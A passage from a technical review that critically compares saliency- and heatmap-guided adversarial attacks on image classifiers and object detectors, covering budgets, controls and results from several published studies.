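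Newer research hasn't settled how these attacks rank. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* that the field still lacked a standard evaluation framework. Without one, the 11.69 points in one study can't be compared with the 11.7% in another, because the surrogates, targets and baselines all differ.

### Making the heatmap part of the goal

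Xia and colleagues use the heatmap mainly to decide how much each pixel may change. Other attacks try to change the heatmap itself and don't necessarily restrict the perturbation to any region. A simple version maximises

$$J(\theta,x+\delta,y)+\lambda\,\|H(x+\delta)-H(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $H(x)$ is now the heatmap before normalisation and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The attacker recomputes the heatmap at every step and differentiates it with respect to the pixels. At the original image, the second term and its gradient are both zero, so the ordinary loss or a random starting change has to set the search in motion.

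This approach assumes that different networks often rely on the same parts of an object, even if their pixel gradients differ. A perturbation that disrupts those parts should transfer better than one that exploits a peculiarity of the surrogate model. Wu and colleagues apply this idea by using attention over a network's extracted features to steer the search towards features that other architectures are likely to share. They report better results than earlier attacks in both white-box and black-box tests on ImageNet classifiers.

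*Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (2020) replaces the usual cross-entropy loss with an attention loss and likewise reports much better transfer. Its method, Attack on Attention, computes its heatmap with a form of relevance propagation rather than Grad-CAM. Relevance propagation traces a class score back through the network layer by layer.

An attack can change the heatmap without changing the prediction. In the 2 × 2 example, the top-left cell has a heat of 2 but slopes of zero. Halving its activation in the first feature map, with the channel weights unchanged, would halve the heat and increase the second term by 1, but to first order the logit wouldn't change. The attack would have used part of its budget on a change that doesn't help against the surrogate and would help against another network only if that network relied on the cell.

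A shifted heatmap also doesn't show that the shift caused the mistake. Li, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial robustness via attention transfer*, found that adversarial attacks tend to move the attention of various architectures to irrelevant regions. To test whether the shift is a cause or a side effect, an experiment would have to compare the two kinds of loss with the same surrogate and perturbation budget, then check whether larger heatmap shifts go with better transfer.

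An attack can also target internal features without moving a heatmap. The attack in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability With an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, 2019) disturbs a chosen layer's feature maps instead of the final output. *Feature Importance-Aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* weights features by their gradients, averaged over many random transformations of the image. The averaging is meant to keep features that belong to the object and cancel those specific to the surrogate model. This addresses the same problem as combining heatmaps from several models but uses only one model.

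*Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (2024) estimates saliency maps without access to a model's gradients. Using these estimates in transfer attacks raised success by 1.4% on average. The study treats higher attack success as evidence of a better explanation, but a map that spreads the attack over a larger area may transfer better while explaining the surrogate less accurately.

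### Searching a salient region without a surrogate

Dai and colleagues use no surrogates. Their Saliency Attack finds the main object with a separate salient-object detector, which needs only the image, and searches for a perturbation by querying the target. It tries changes of $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ on square blocks inside the object, keeps the block with the greatest effect and divides it into smaller blocks. With at most 10,000 queries per image, it fooled Inception v3 on 92.4% of 10,000 ImageNet images while changing 3.4% of the pixels. Square Attack, a leading black-box method at the time, succeeded on 99.6% but changed 99% of the pixels. Most of the difference in area comes from the search method, since the same search over the whole image changed 4.2% of the pixels in a test on 1,000 images. In that test, restricting the search to the object reduced the average number of queries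 from 2,563 to 1,958 and the success rate from 95.5% to 93.6%. Searching only the background was less effective, averaging 3,128 queries and succeeding 78.2% of the time.

*Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (2021) also found that a search converged more easily inside a region chosen by an attention map, but showed this on only one image. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) divided the search into superpixels, which need no heatmap. Together with a new search method, this raised success by an average of 2.10% over existing black-box attacks, mostly on models built to resist such attacks.

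## A controlled test of placement at an equal budget

Judging a map requires comparing it with an unguided attack under the same limits, a shuffled map and an inverted map. Each experiment described so far left out at least one of these comparisons. Shirian and Vadaei (2026) ran all three in their October preprint, *Don't Waste the Noise*. They used an input-gradient map, which has a separate value for every pixel, rather than a Grad-CAM heatmap, so their experiment tests whether placement matters but provides only indirect evidence about Grad-CAM.

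### A shared budget with a cap on each pixel

Every attack in the main comparison had to choose its perturbation from the same set:

$$\Big\{\delta:\; x+\delta\in[0,1]^D,\quad |\delta_i|\le E_i,\quad \frac{\|\delta\|_1}{D}\le b\Big\}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of colour values in the image, $E_i$ is the cap on the change to value $i$, and $b$ is the average change allowed per value. Shirian and Vadaei set $b$ to 4/255. They drew a random cap for each pixel, with a mean of 12/255 and a standard deviation of about 2/255, and applied it to all three of that pixel's colour values. The caps don't depend on the heatmap.

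All pixels share the L1 budget, so changing one pixel less allows a larger change to another. Without caps, the best first-order plan is to put the whole budget into the steepest value. With caps, the attacker changes the steepest value up to its cap, then the next steepest, until the budget runs out. In the four-pixel example with slopes of 4, 3, 1 and 1, a total of 0.4 and a cap of 0.2 allow the maximum change to the first two pixels. That gains 1.4, compared with 0.9 for changing all four pixels by 0.1.

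In the experiment, the average cap is three times the average budget, so the attacker can perturb about a third of the image up to its caps. The hottest 10% of pixels can therefore receive only about 30% of the budget, however heavily the attack concentrates on them.

### The map and the centred reward

The map comes from the slopes of the true class's logit $z_y$ at the clean image. For each pixel $p$, Shirian and Vadaei average the absolute slopes over the three colours:

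$$s_p=\frac13\sum_{c=1}^{3}\left|\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial x_{c,p}}\right|.$$

The attack clips the highest 0.5% of the scores so that a few spikes don't dominate, then rescales the rest into a map $M$ with a mean of 1 and values between 0.05 and 8. It computes this map only once.

This map, unlike a Grad-CAM heatmap, shows how sensitive the true class's logit is to each pixel. But it doesn't cover the other classes' logits, so it can miss places where a change would strengthen a rival class, as Grad-CAM can.

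The map enters as a preference in the objective, and no pixel is off limits. To the usual loss, the attack adds $\lambda$ times the reward

$$R=\frac{1}{Db}\sum_i(M_i-1)\,|\delta_i|,$$

with a slightly smoothed version of $|\delta_i|$ that has a usable gradient at zero. Subtracting 1 centres the reward. Changes to pixels with above-average heat earn something, and changes to the others cost something.

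For the four-pixel example, dividing the slopes by their mean gives $M=(1.78, 1.33, 0.44, 0.44)$. An even change of 0.1 gives no net gain because the positive and negative contributions cancel. Moving the whole budget to the first two pixels gives a net gain of 0.56, and moving it to the last two gives −0.56.

The search starts from a random perturbation and takes 50 steps. Each step moves every colour value by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of a running average of the gradient. The attack then clips the changes to the caps and the valid pixel range and projects them back into the L1 budget. It returns the image from the search that has the largest probability margin for a wrong class.

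### Results on ten robust networks

Shirian and Vadaei attacked ten networks built to resist adversarial perturbations, including CNNs and vision transformers. They used only images the network had classified correctly and counted any wrong label as a success. The baselines were two versions of APGD (Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size) and the Probability Margin Attack (PMA), which raises the probability of a wrong class relative to the true one. All ran for 50 steps on the same images, with the same caps and budget.

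| Dataset and network | Best baseline | With the map | Gain in points | Guided change in hottest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 10.28% | 17.98% | 7.70 | 30.36% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 12.80% | 20.25% | 7.45 | 29.14% |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-S12 | 17.03% | 22.52% | 5.49 | 25.19% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 28.44% | 35.41% | 6.97 | 24.96% |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-S12 | 30.83% | 33.35% | 2.52 | 22.77% |
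| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 25.38% | 32.53% | 7.15 | 26.22% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 27.00% | 42.90% | 15.90 | 21.60% |
| ImageNet, network by Peng and colleagues | 37.20% | 54.90% | 17.70 | 20.83% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 34.10% | 44.00% | 9.90 | 19.41% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 28.20% | 36.00% | 7.80 | 19.15% |

The guided attack outperformed the baselines on every network, by 2.52 to 17.70 points. Sampling error doesn't explain this, since even the smallest gain has a 95% confidence interval of 2.00 to 3.06 points. The guided attack also used slightly less of the L1 budget than the baselines.

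The baselines put only 10.6% to 11.3% of their change into the hottest 10% of pixels, so they spread it almost evenly. This probably comes from combining signed steps with the L1 projection. Once every value has moved in the direction set by its gradient, a signed step adds the same amount to each change and the projection removes that amount again, so pixels with large gradients change no more than pixels with small ones.

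On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the guided attack concentrated the change in the hottest pixels almost as much as the caps allow. The 30.36% on WRN-94-16 is about the maximum. In a smaller test on WRN-28-10, the hottest fifth of the pixels received 57% of the change, compared with a limit of about 60%. The soft preference therefore worked almost like a hard mask that confined the change to the hottest third of the image, with most pixels there at their caps.

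Success rates stayed the same when Shirian and Vadaei removed one of the 50 steps to make up for the extra gradient computation the map requires, so that computation doesn't account for the gain. The map also helped with each of four loss functions. With the probability margin, for example, it raised success on ImageNet from 26.6% to 43.8%.

### Shuffled, inverted and smoothed maps

To find out why the map helps, Shirian and Vadaei repeated the attack with altered maps on 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 500 from ImageNet. The shuffled map moves the real map's values to random pixels, and they averaged its results over five shuffles. The inverted map reverses the order, so the least sensitive pixels get the highest values.

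| Map | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Shuffled | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Inverted | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| Smoothed | 17.6% | 34.4% | 36.2% |
| Real | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

The shuffled map separates the benefit of distributing the budget unevenly from the benefit of putting it in the right places. On CIFAR-10, uneven distribution added 4.0 points and correct placement added another 5.4. The gains were 4.3 and 9.7 points on CIFAR-100, and 5.2 and 7.6 on ImageNet. Between 31% and 43% of the total improvement therefore needed no information about the network. If the real map had been compared only with no map, all of the improvement would have been attributed to the map.

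Hu and colleagues showed an advantage over random pixels only in the loss. In this test, the real map also achieves a higher success rate with the same L1 budget and caps. This is the clearest evidence so far that a map can direct an attack to better pixels.

The shuffled map doesn't fully separate the effect of placement from the effect of distributing the change unevenly. If shuffling had made placement independent of sensitivity, about 10% of the change would have landed on the hottest 10% of pixels in the unshuffled map. The actual share was 13.4% to 13.7%, compared with 10.5% to 10.7% without a map. Some of the gain credited to uneven distribution may therefore come from better placement.

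Under the first-order argument, distributing the perturbation unevenly should not help by itself. A random third of the pixels holds a third of the total slope on average, and each pixel can move three times as far, so the two effects cancel. By the same argument, an inverted map should do worse than no map, but it did 4.3 points better on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 points better on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet it did 0.6 points worse, a difference of only three images.

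One possible reason is that the reward's penalty pushes changes on cold pixels back towards zero, but a change can remain where the loss is steep enough. This leaves more of the budget for sensitive pixels. The inverted attack on CIFAR-10 fits this explanation. It put 12.8% of its change into the most sensitive fifth of the pixels, compared with 21.1% without a map, but the most sensitive 1% received slightly more than they did without a map. An inverted hard mask would have excluded those pixels altogether and been a stricter control.

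Another possible explanation is how the target networks were trained. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 commonly uses changes of up to 8/255 on every pixel. An even spread of 4/255 stays well inside that range, whereas any uneven spread with caps around 12/255 takes some pixels beyond it. Testing the same maps on networks trained without adversarial examples would help distinguish these explanations.

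Success also depends on the strength of the reward, $\lambda$. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 10.2% at $\lambda=0$ to 20.6% at 0.35, then fell to 14.7% at 1, even though the share of change on the hottest pixels kept rising. At $\lambda=1$, the real map did hardly better than a shuffled one did at the normal setting. Shirian and Vadaei chose $\lambda$ based on the real map's success on separate images, which may put the altered maps at a slight disadvantage. Their choice of 0.2 on ImageNet was cautious, since 0.75 would have raised success from 36.8% to 43.0%.

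### Could a coarse map do the same?

The smoothed map kept 79% of the original map's advantage over using no map on CIFAR-10, 75% on CIFAR-100 and 95% on ImageNet. The attack therefore doesn't depend on picking out individual pixels. This is encouraging for attacks guided by Grad-CAM, whose maps are inherently coarse, and it fits the suspicion that a blurred mask can succeed if it covers the sensitive area.

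But a smoothed gradient map still measures sensitivity, and an equally smooth Grad-CAM map could highlight a different region. Shirian and Vadaei also don't state how widely they smoothed, so their result can't be matched to a 7 × 7 grid of cells.

The missing experiment is to rescale a Grad-CAM heatmap to a mean of 1, put it into the same reward, and compare it with the real and shuffled gradient maps. The shuffled version of the heatmap should move whole cells, or use the heatmap of a different image, so that it has the same smooth shape. Shuffling single pixels would change the texture of the heatmap as well as the position of the heat.

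### Better results without a map

With the uncentred reward, which uses $M_i$ instead of $M_i-1$, the attack succeeded on only 3.9% of CIFAR-10 images, 13.7% of CIFAR-100 images and 20.4% of ImageNet images. All three rates are lower than with no map. Shirian and Vadaei conclude that the reward needs to penalise changes in cold areas as well as encourage them in hot ones.

The algebra points to the search method instead. Ignoring the small smoothing term, the two rewards differ by

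$$\frac1{Db}\sum_iM_i|\delta_i|-\frac1{Db}\sum_i(M_i-1)|\delta_i|=\frac{\|\delta\|_1}{Db},$$

which equals 1 whenever the attack spends its whole budget. Among perturbations that do so, both rewards rank every placement in the same order. A perfect search would find nearly the same perturbation with either, so most of the 15.7-point difference on CIFAR-10 must come from the signed steps. The uncentred reward pushes every change away from zero, which may preserve the random signs of the starting perturbation even where the loss calls for the opposite sign.

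Attacks designed for L1 budgets don't have this problem to the same degree. L1-APGD adjusts how many values it changes at each step and concentrates on those with the most influence. FMN, a fast minimum-norm attack, searches for a small successful perturbation by adapting the size limit as it goes. Shirian and Vadaei adapted both to their budget and caps and reported the results in an appendix:

| Dataset and network | Guided attack | Adapted FMN | Adapted L1-APGD |
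|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 17.98% | 22.88% | 32.55% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 32.53% | 43.23% | 49.19% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 36.00% | 16.50% | 69.00% |

L1-APGD, which uses no map, beat the guided attack by 14.6 to 33 points. Shirian and Vadaei acknowledge that their method isn't the strongest L1 attack and fairly present it as an improvement to APGD and PMA. In the main result, then, the map mostly makes up for a search that spreads an L1 budget too evenly. L1-APGD finds better places to perturb from the current gradient, which it recomputes at every step, while the map is computed once, from the clean image.

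The difference is even larger without caps. On the same CIFAR-10 network, ordinary L1-APGD succeeded on 84.03% of the images with a total L1 change of 12. The guided attack succeeded on 18.01% with an average limit of 4/255, which adds up to about 48 for a CIFAR-10 image, or about four times the budget. Shirian and Vadaei warn against using these results to measure the effect of the caps because the budgets differ, but the larger budget can't explain the guided attack's lower success.

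Nobody has reported results for L1-APGD with the reward added. If the map still helped L1-APGD, it would contain information that a good search doesn't find by itself within 50 steps.

### More visible changes

Concentrating the change made it easier to see. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 16.2 to 16.9 on the 0–255 scale for the guided attack, compared with 10.8 to 13.7 for the baselines. SSIM was lower for the guided attack than for the baselines, at 0.955 compared with about 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.937 compared with about 0.95 on ImageNet. LPIPS and DISTS, which compare images using the features of a neural network, also showed more distortion. The pattern was the same among images for which both attacks fooled the classifier.

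This is partly due to the choice of norm. Moving a third of the values by 12/255 has the same L1 size as moving all of them by 4/255, but its L2 length is 73% greater. At equal L2 length, a mask over a third of the image would have to contain more than 58% of the total slope to beat a signed step over the whole image, and Shirian and Vadaei don't report the share their mask contains. Their comparison therefore doesn't establish that the map would help an attacker who wants the least visible change.

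### Why robust networks have sparse gradient maps

All ten networks were robust, which may have made the gradient map unusually useful. Researchers had noticed for years that adversarial training makes input-gradient maps sparser, with most pixels near zero and the rest along the object. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical reason for this in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*.

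Under an L∞ limit, the worst perturbation raises the loss roughly in proportion to the sum of the absolute slopes, so adversarial training resembles adding a penalty on that sum. Such penalties tend to set small entries to exactly zero.

Suppose a linear classifier must produce a score of 1 from two pixels with values of 1 and 0.5. Weights of 0.8 and 0.4 do this with the smallest L2 norm, but an L∞ perturbation of 0.1 can then lower the score by up to 0.12. Weights of 1 and 0 also produce a score of 1, and the same perturbation budget can lower it by only 0.10. L∞ training therefore favors weights of 1 and 0, even though the weaker pixel carries some evidence. With those weights, the gradient map has a single nonzero entry.

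Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for classifiers $f$ with two classes and one hidden layer of ReLU units. As the training images and hidden units grow in number, and the perturbation budget and the penalty on large weights shrink to zero at matching rates, training approaches a classifier that makes the fewest possible errors as measured by its loss. Among the classifiers that do equally well, it selects one that minimises

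$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,d\mu(x)+\alpha\,[f].$$

The first term is the average L1 size of the gradient over the data, $[f]$ measures the network's complexity through its weights, and $\alpha$ balances the two. The theorem concerns a method closely related to standard adversarial training, which matches it exactly only for certain losses. Lunk and colleagues don't extend the proof to deep networks.

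Their experiments suggest that the same effect occurs in deep networks. They measured gradients in ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 models on ImageNet, trained with different values of $\epsilon$. Adversarial training reduced the average L1 size of the gradient and increased the share of its entries below a fixed threshold. That share would also rise if every entry shrank, but Hoyer sparsity, which compares the L1 and L2 sizes and so ignores overall scale, rose too. Consistent with the two-pixel example, it didn't rise with L2 adversarial training or stronger weight penalties.

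A sparse map concentrates the slope in fewer pixels, so choosing the right pixels matters more. The gains Shirian and Vadaei measured may therefore be smaller on ordinary networks, whose gradient maps are noisier. The theory doesn't predict that Grad-CAM heatmaps become sparser too, because it concerns slopes at the input, while Grad-CAM uses slopes and activations at a late layer.

### Where ordinary attacks put their changes

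An attack without a map may still end up changing the regions that a heatmap highlights. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* measures this overlap for 5,000 ImageNet images. The score is

$$\frac{\|B\odot\delta\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2},$$

where $B$ is 1 on the hottest 30% of a CAM map and 0 elsewhere. It reaches 1 if the whole perturbation lies in the hot region. An even perturbation scores $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 0.55, so a score has to be well above that before it suggests any preference for the region.

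Iterative FGSM had the lowest overlap of the four attacks tested, as expected from an attack that changes every pixel according to the sign of its gradient. StrAttack, which is designed to confine its changes to a few groups of neighbouring pixels, had the highest. The ranking was similar with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, and with RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the classifier's score.

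Overlap doesn't mean that the hot region is the best place to attack. The same researchers tested this by repeating attacks that were allowed to change fewer pixels. In one version, they divided each image into cells of 13 × 13 pixels and removed the perturbation from one cell at a time. They recorded how far the true class's logit rose and the target class's fell, then excluded the cells that contributed least.

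With ResNet, this selection cut the number of colour values changed by the Carlini–Wagner attack by more than 90%, from 268,117 to 21,103. The attack still succeeded on every image, and its L2 length rose only from 0.697 to 0.727. Iterative FGSM changed 61,055 values instead of 266,031 and succeeded on 96.7% of the images.

In the other version, they confined a targeted attack to the hottest part of the true class's CAM heatmap, and the perturbation had to become much larger. For a flatworm image that StrAttack caused to be classified as a knot, the largest L2 change in any cell rose from 0.25 to 1.2. This is a single example, but a plausible explanation is that the attack had been adding evidence for a knot outside the region that supported "flatworm", which the mask prevented. The measured sensitivity of a successful perturbation was therefore a better guide to placement than the true class's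 heatmap.

Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, compute the same overlap score but replace CAM with a saliency map like JSMA's, which is closer to the attack's own gradient. Their attack, ATOS, penalises the number of overlapping pixel groups it changes and scored higher than StrAttack. When the target was the class to which ResNet-152 gave the lowest probability, ATOS changed 3,455 pixels on average and succeeded on every image, while StrAttack changed 22,894 and succeeded on 97.9%. No heatmap guided either attack, so a search for compact changes can find sensitive regions without one.

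Heshmati and colleagues also attacked robust versions of ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. They relaxed the limits until ATOS succeeded, by which point the changes were visible. In their examples, the altered areas began to resemble parts of the new class. A successful attack on a robust network may therefore require adding recognisable features of the new class, and the best place for them needn't be where the evidence for the old class was.

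### Fooling a classifier from the corner

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, devised the visible patch that Qian and colleagues tested near a corner of the image. In a white-box attack, it fooled Inception v3 with very high success rates while covering at most 2% of the pixels and none of the main object. The patch could also work on other images and in other positions.

*Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), which tests defences against such patches, however, describes LaVAN as highly sensitive to the location of the noise. The two findings are compatible if noise optimised for one spot works mainly there, while noise optimised over many spots works more widely. The 2018 paper's own tests used patches along the border, where they were least likely to cover the object. The smallest patch measured 42 × 42 pixels, about 2% of the image.

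*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) gives examples in which LaVAN caused a network to misclassify a daisy as a jaguar and a subway train as a milk can. The noise sometimes looks like a miniature of the target class. The patch acts as a second object for the classifier and leaves the evidence for the daisy intact. A Grad-CAM mask for the daisy would exclude the empty corner.

The total change need not be large. If a patch covers 2% of the colour values and no value can change by more than 1, the average change over the image is at most 0.02, or about 5/255, which is close to the 4/255 that Shirian and Vadaei allowed. But the patch could not work the same way under their caps, which limit most pixels to changes of about 12/255, while *LaVAN* can turn a black pixel white. Their networks were also robust, whereas Inception v3 had no defence. How much an attacker gains from aiming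 at the object therefore depends heavily on how much each pixel can change.

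## Object detectors, which have no single class score

A classifier gives the whole image one score per class, so the score for Grad-CAM to trace back is obvious. An object detector draws a box around each object in a scene, so it must score hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes. An attacker who wants a heatmap must first decide which of those scores to explain, and no choice covers the whole output.

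### Boxes, scores and pruning

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector's usual output as four numbers for each candidate box's position and size, and a probability for each class. Many detectors add an objectness score, the probability that the box contains any object. One-stage detectors such as YOLOv3 compute all of this in one pass, while two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then classify them.

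One object usually produces many overlapping candidate boxes, and most convolutional detectors remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression (NMS). For each class, NMS keeps the box with the highest score and discards boxes that overlap it too much. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

Suppose a detector produces two candidate boxes for the same dog, both 100 × 100 pixels, with the second 10 pixels to the right of the first. They share 9,000 pixels and together cover 11,000, so their IoU is 0.82. The first has a score of 0.9 and the second 0.8. NMS discards the lower-scoring box when the IoU is above 0.5, so the detector reports only the first. If an attack lowers the first score to 0.2 and leaves the second unchanged, NMS keeps the second box instead, and the detector still reports a dog, 10 pixels to the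 right.

The attack removes most of the score it targets but would barely lower mean average precision (mAP), the standard accuracy measure. mAP combines how many reported boxes are correct with how many objects the detector finds, averaged over classes. On COCO, it's also averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. If the first box matched the annotated one exactly, the second still counts as correct at seven of the ten thresholds.

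### Which box, which score, which layer

Grad-CAM needs a single score and a single layer at which to compute that score's gradients. In the dog example, a map for the first box would use the gradients of the first box's score. The second box's score may depend on pixels at the dog's right edge that have low values in this map, and a hard mask made from the map would prevent the attack from changing them.

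The choice of score matters even for a single box. YOLOv3 multiplies objectness $p$ by the class probability $s_c$, and the slope of the product is

$$\frac{\partial (p\,s_c)}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=s_c\frac{\partial p}{\partial A^k_{ij}}+p\,\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

With objectness $p=0.9$ and class score $s_c=0.5$, the gradient of their product gives the class gradient nearly twice the weight of the objectness gradient. Heatmaps for $p$, $s_c$ and the product can therefore have three different shapes, and none of them explains the box's position.

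Grad-CAM also requires choosing a layer, which matters here because YOLOv3 predicts large objects on a coarse grid and small ones on finer grids. The last layer before the finest predictions does not affect a box from the coarse grid, so Grad-CAM computed at that layer returns a blank map for that box.

### Suppressing the evidence for twenty boxes

Chen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance Attack on Detectors*, dealt with the first problem by making one map for many boxes. Their method, RAD, grew out of the Attack on Attention described earlier and also uses relevance propagation. For a set $T$ of $m$ chosen class outputs, with probabilities $y$, the relevance at the output layer is

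$$R_n=\begin{cases}y_n(1-y_n)&\text{if }n\in T,\\[1mm]-\dfrac{y_n}{m}\displaystyle\sum_{i\in T}y_i&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Relevance propagation then carries these starting values back to the pixels. For example, if two chosen outputs are 0.9 and 0.8 and another output is 0.3, the starting values are 0.09, 0.16 and −0.255. A pixel's relevance rises when it supports the chosen boxes and falls when it supports other outputs.

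RAD changes the image, under an ordinary L∞ limit, to suppress the map itself rather than using the map as a mask. Chen and colleagues targeted the 20 most confident outputs and found that the exact selection rule made little difference, but the kind of score made a large difference. An attack built on YOLOv3 reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP from 40.7 to 32.5 when it targeted box sizes, and to 20.5 when it targeted class scores.

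The main experiment used all 5,000 COCO validation images, ten steps and a limit of 16/255, with YOLOv3 as the surrogate. DAG, the main competitor, attacks the class scores of many candidate boxes directly. The final version of RAD also averages its gradient over darker copies of the image, a technique for improving transfer. These are the resulting mAPs:

| Detector | Clean | Random noise | DAG | RAD, plain gradient | RAD, averaged gradient |
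|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (surrogate) | 33.4 | 31.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| SSD512 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 20.8 | 18.1 | 14.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.7 | 31.6 | 23.4 | 20.5 | 17.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | 42.1 | 35.0 | 26.8 | 24.3 | 20.4 |
| EfficientDet | 53.9 | 48.6 | 40.6 | 39.9 | 35.0 |

RAD more than halved the mAP of six of the eight unseen detectors, although the abstract claims it did so for all eight. Of the other two, Hybrid Task Cascade lost 49% and EfficientDet lost 35%.

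Averaged over the eight, mAP was 27.5 under DAG and 21.1 under RAD. With a plain gradient, RAD lowered mAP only to 25.0, so averaging over darker copies accounted for 3.9 of the 6.4 points of its lead. DAG wasn't tested with this averaging. It's hard to guess what DAG would have gained, because the averaging doesn't help every attack (PGD perturbations built on a classifier transferred slightly worse with it). On this evidence, the relevance map itself is worth about 2.5 points, a modest improvement.

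Chen and colleagues show an example in which RAD's perturbation has a clear structure and is concentrated in distinct areas, and they credit this for the transfer. Their experiments don't test the effect of placement, since none confines DAG's perturbation to the same areas or moves RAD's elsewhere.

### Finding the pixels by hiding the others

A map can also be computed without access to the network's internals. Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, replaced the class map with a set of pixels that is enough to cause the detection. The tool ReX hides parts of the image, checks whether the detector still reports the object, and ranks the pixels by their responsibility for the result. It then searches for a minimal set that produces the same detection with everything else masked. This method needs no gradients, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a score or a layer,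 but still has to pick a box.

These sets often lie at least partly outside the box, as they did for about 62% of 5,437 YOLOv11 detections, so the detector was using the surroundings. Simple changes such as blur or noise removed 7.8% of detections when applied to the part inside the box and 3.3% when applied to the part outside, although the successful changes outside covered a much smaller area.

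Navaratnarajah and colleagues then took three existing black-box attacks and ran each with and without the restriction to these pixels. This is close to the full-image control that the Olivetti experiment lacked. Square Attack and PRFA had the same L2 limit in both versions, and Sparse-RS could change 0.5% of the pixels in both. All the images contained a single detection, and success meant removing it or adding a false one:

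| Attack | Removed, whole image | Removed, restricted | Added, whole image | Added, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 27.7% | 24.0% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| PRFA | 17.7% | 11.2% | 55.6% | 56.4% |
| Sparse-RS | 76.9% | 64.1% | 88.2% | 73.7% |

Restricting the attacks to causal pixels lowered success in five of the six comparisons, as expected when an attack has fewer options. It also reduced the share of the image that Square Attack changed when removing detections from 98.7% to 7.2%. The strongest support for the restriction came from PRFA, which added false detections slightly more often with it, using a perturbation with less than a fifth of the L2 norm.

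However, the guided attack wasn't compared with an attack on a random region of the same size and compactness, so the benefit may come partly from attacking any small area. In one comparison close to this, the attacks had no access to confidence scores and had the same limit on perceptual distortion. Noise in a band around the box removed 10% of detections, while one version of the guided attack removed 28%. But that version also tried several masks and refined the best one, so placement wasn't the only difference.

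The search for the pixels also takes many queries, about 2,125 calls to the detector for each image. Restricted Sparse-RS then needed 268 queries on average to remove a detection, against 432 without the restriction. With the search included, the restricted attack used more than five times as many queries as the unrestricted one. An attacker who tries several goals on one image can reuse the same set of pixels.

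A set of pixels that is sufficient for a detection may also be unnecessary. If a dog's head and body are each enough for a detection, ruining the head leaves the detection in place. Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest this as a reason for their failed attacks, since ReX gives them only one set for each object. Images with several detections were even harder to attack. In the appendix, Square Attack's removal rate on these images falls to 4.4% without the restriction and 4.2% with it, although the main text describes the results as similar to the rest.

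### Learning the weights during the attack

The newest detectors are often transformers. DETR, the first of these, splits an image's features into tokens, uses attention to share information among them, and outputs a small set of boxes. Its training matches each object with one box, so it doesn't need NMS, and it has no dense grid of objectness scores.

Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, gave up on explaining the detector and let the attack find its own map. Their method, AFOG, writes the perturbation as $\delta=W\odot P$, where $P$ starts as random noise and $W$ starts at 1 everywhere. Both change at every step to raise a loss that covers the positions and classes of all detected objects. If $g$ is the slope of that loss with respect to the pixels, the chain rule gives

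$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial W_i}=P_i\,g_i,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial P_i}=W_i\,g_i.$$

The weight of a pixel therefore grows where the current change already raises the loss and shrinks where the change lowers it. It behaves more like an adjustable step size than a heatmap of evidence, and it should help most in a short attack with a random start. If each step is 2/255, a pixel whose change starts at −8/255 when it should be positive needs four steps to return to zero, and a smaller weight reduces how much that pixel weakens the attack until then.

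With ten steps and an L∞ limit of 8/255, AFOG cut the mAP of a DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone from 42.1 to 4.1, and that of a detector built on the Swin-L transformer from 56.8 to 7.3. Yahn and colleagues also ran the attack without the map on all 12 transformers to test the map's effect. Using the map improved the results by 15.1% on average, and the largest improvement was 30.6%, on the InternImage detector.

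Those are relative differences in an mAP that was already very low. InternImage scored 56.9 on clean images and 7.3 under the full attack, so it would have scored about 10 without the map. The plain attack did over 80% of the damage. AFOG also changes about 97% of the image, so it "focuses" by changing some areas more than others. As with the masks on classifiers, any gain at an equal L∞ limit must come from a better search. Testing a shuffled or fixed $W$ would show how much of that gain depends on location. The printed failures suggest that location matters somewhat. In one, the learned map missed a fire hydrant and the detector still found it.

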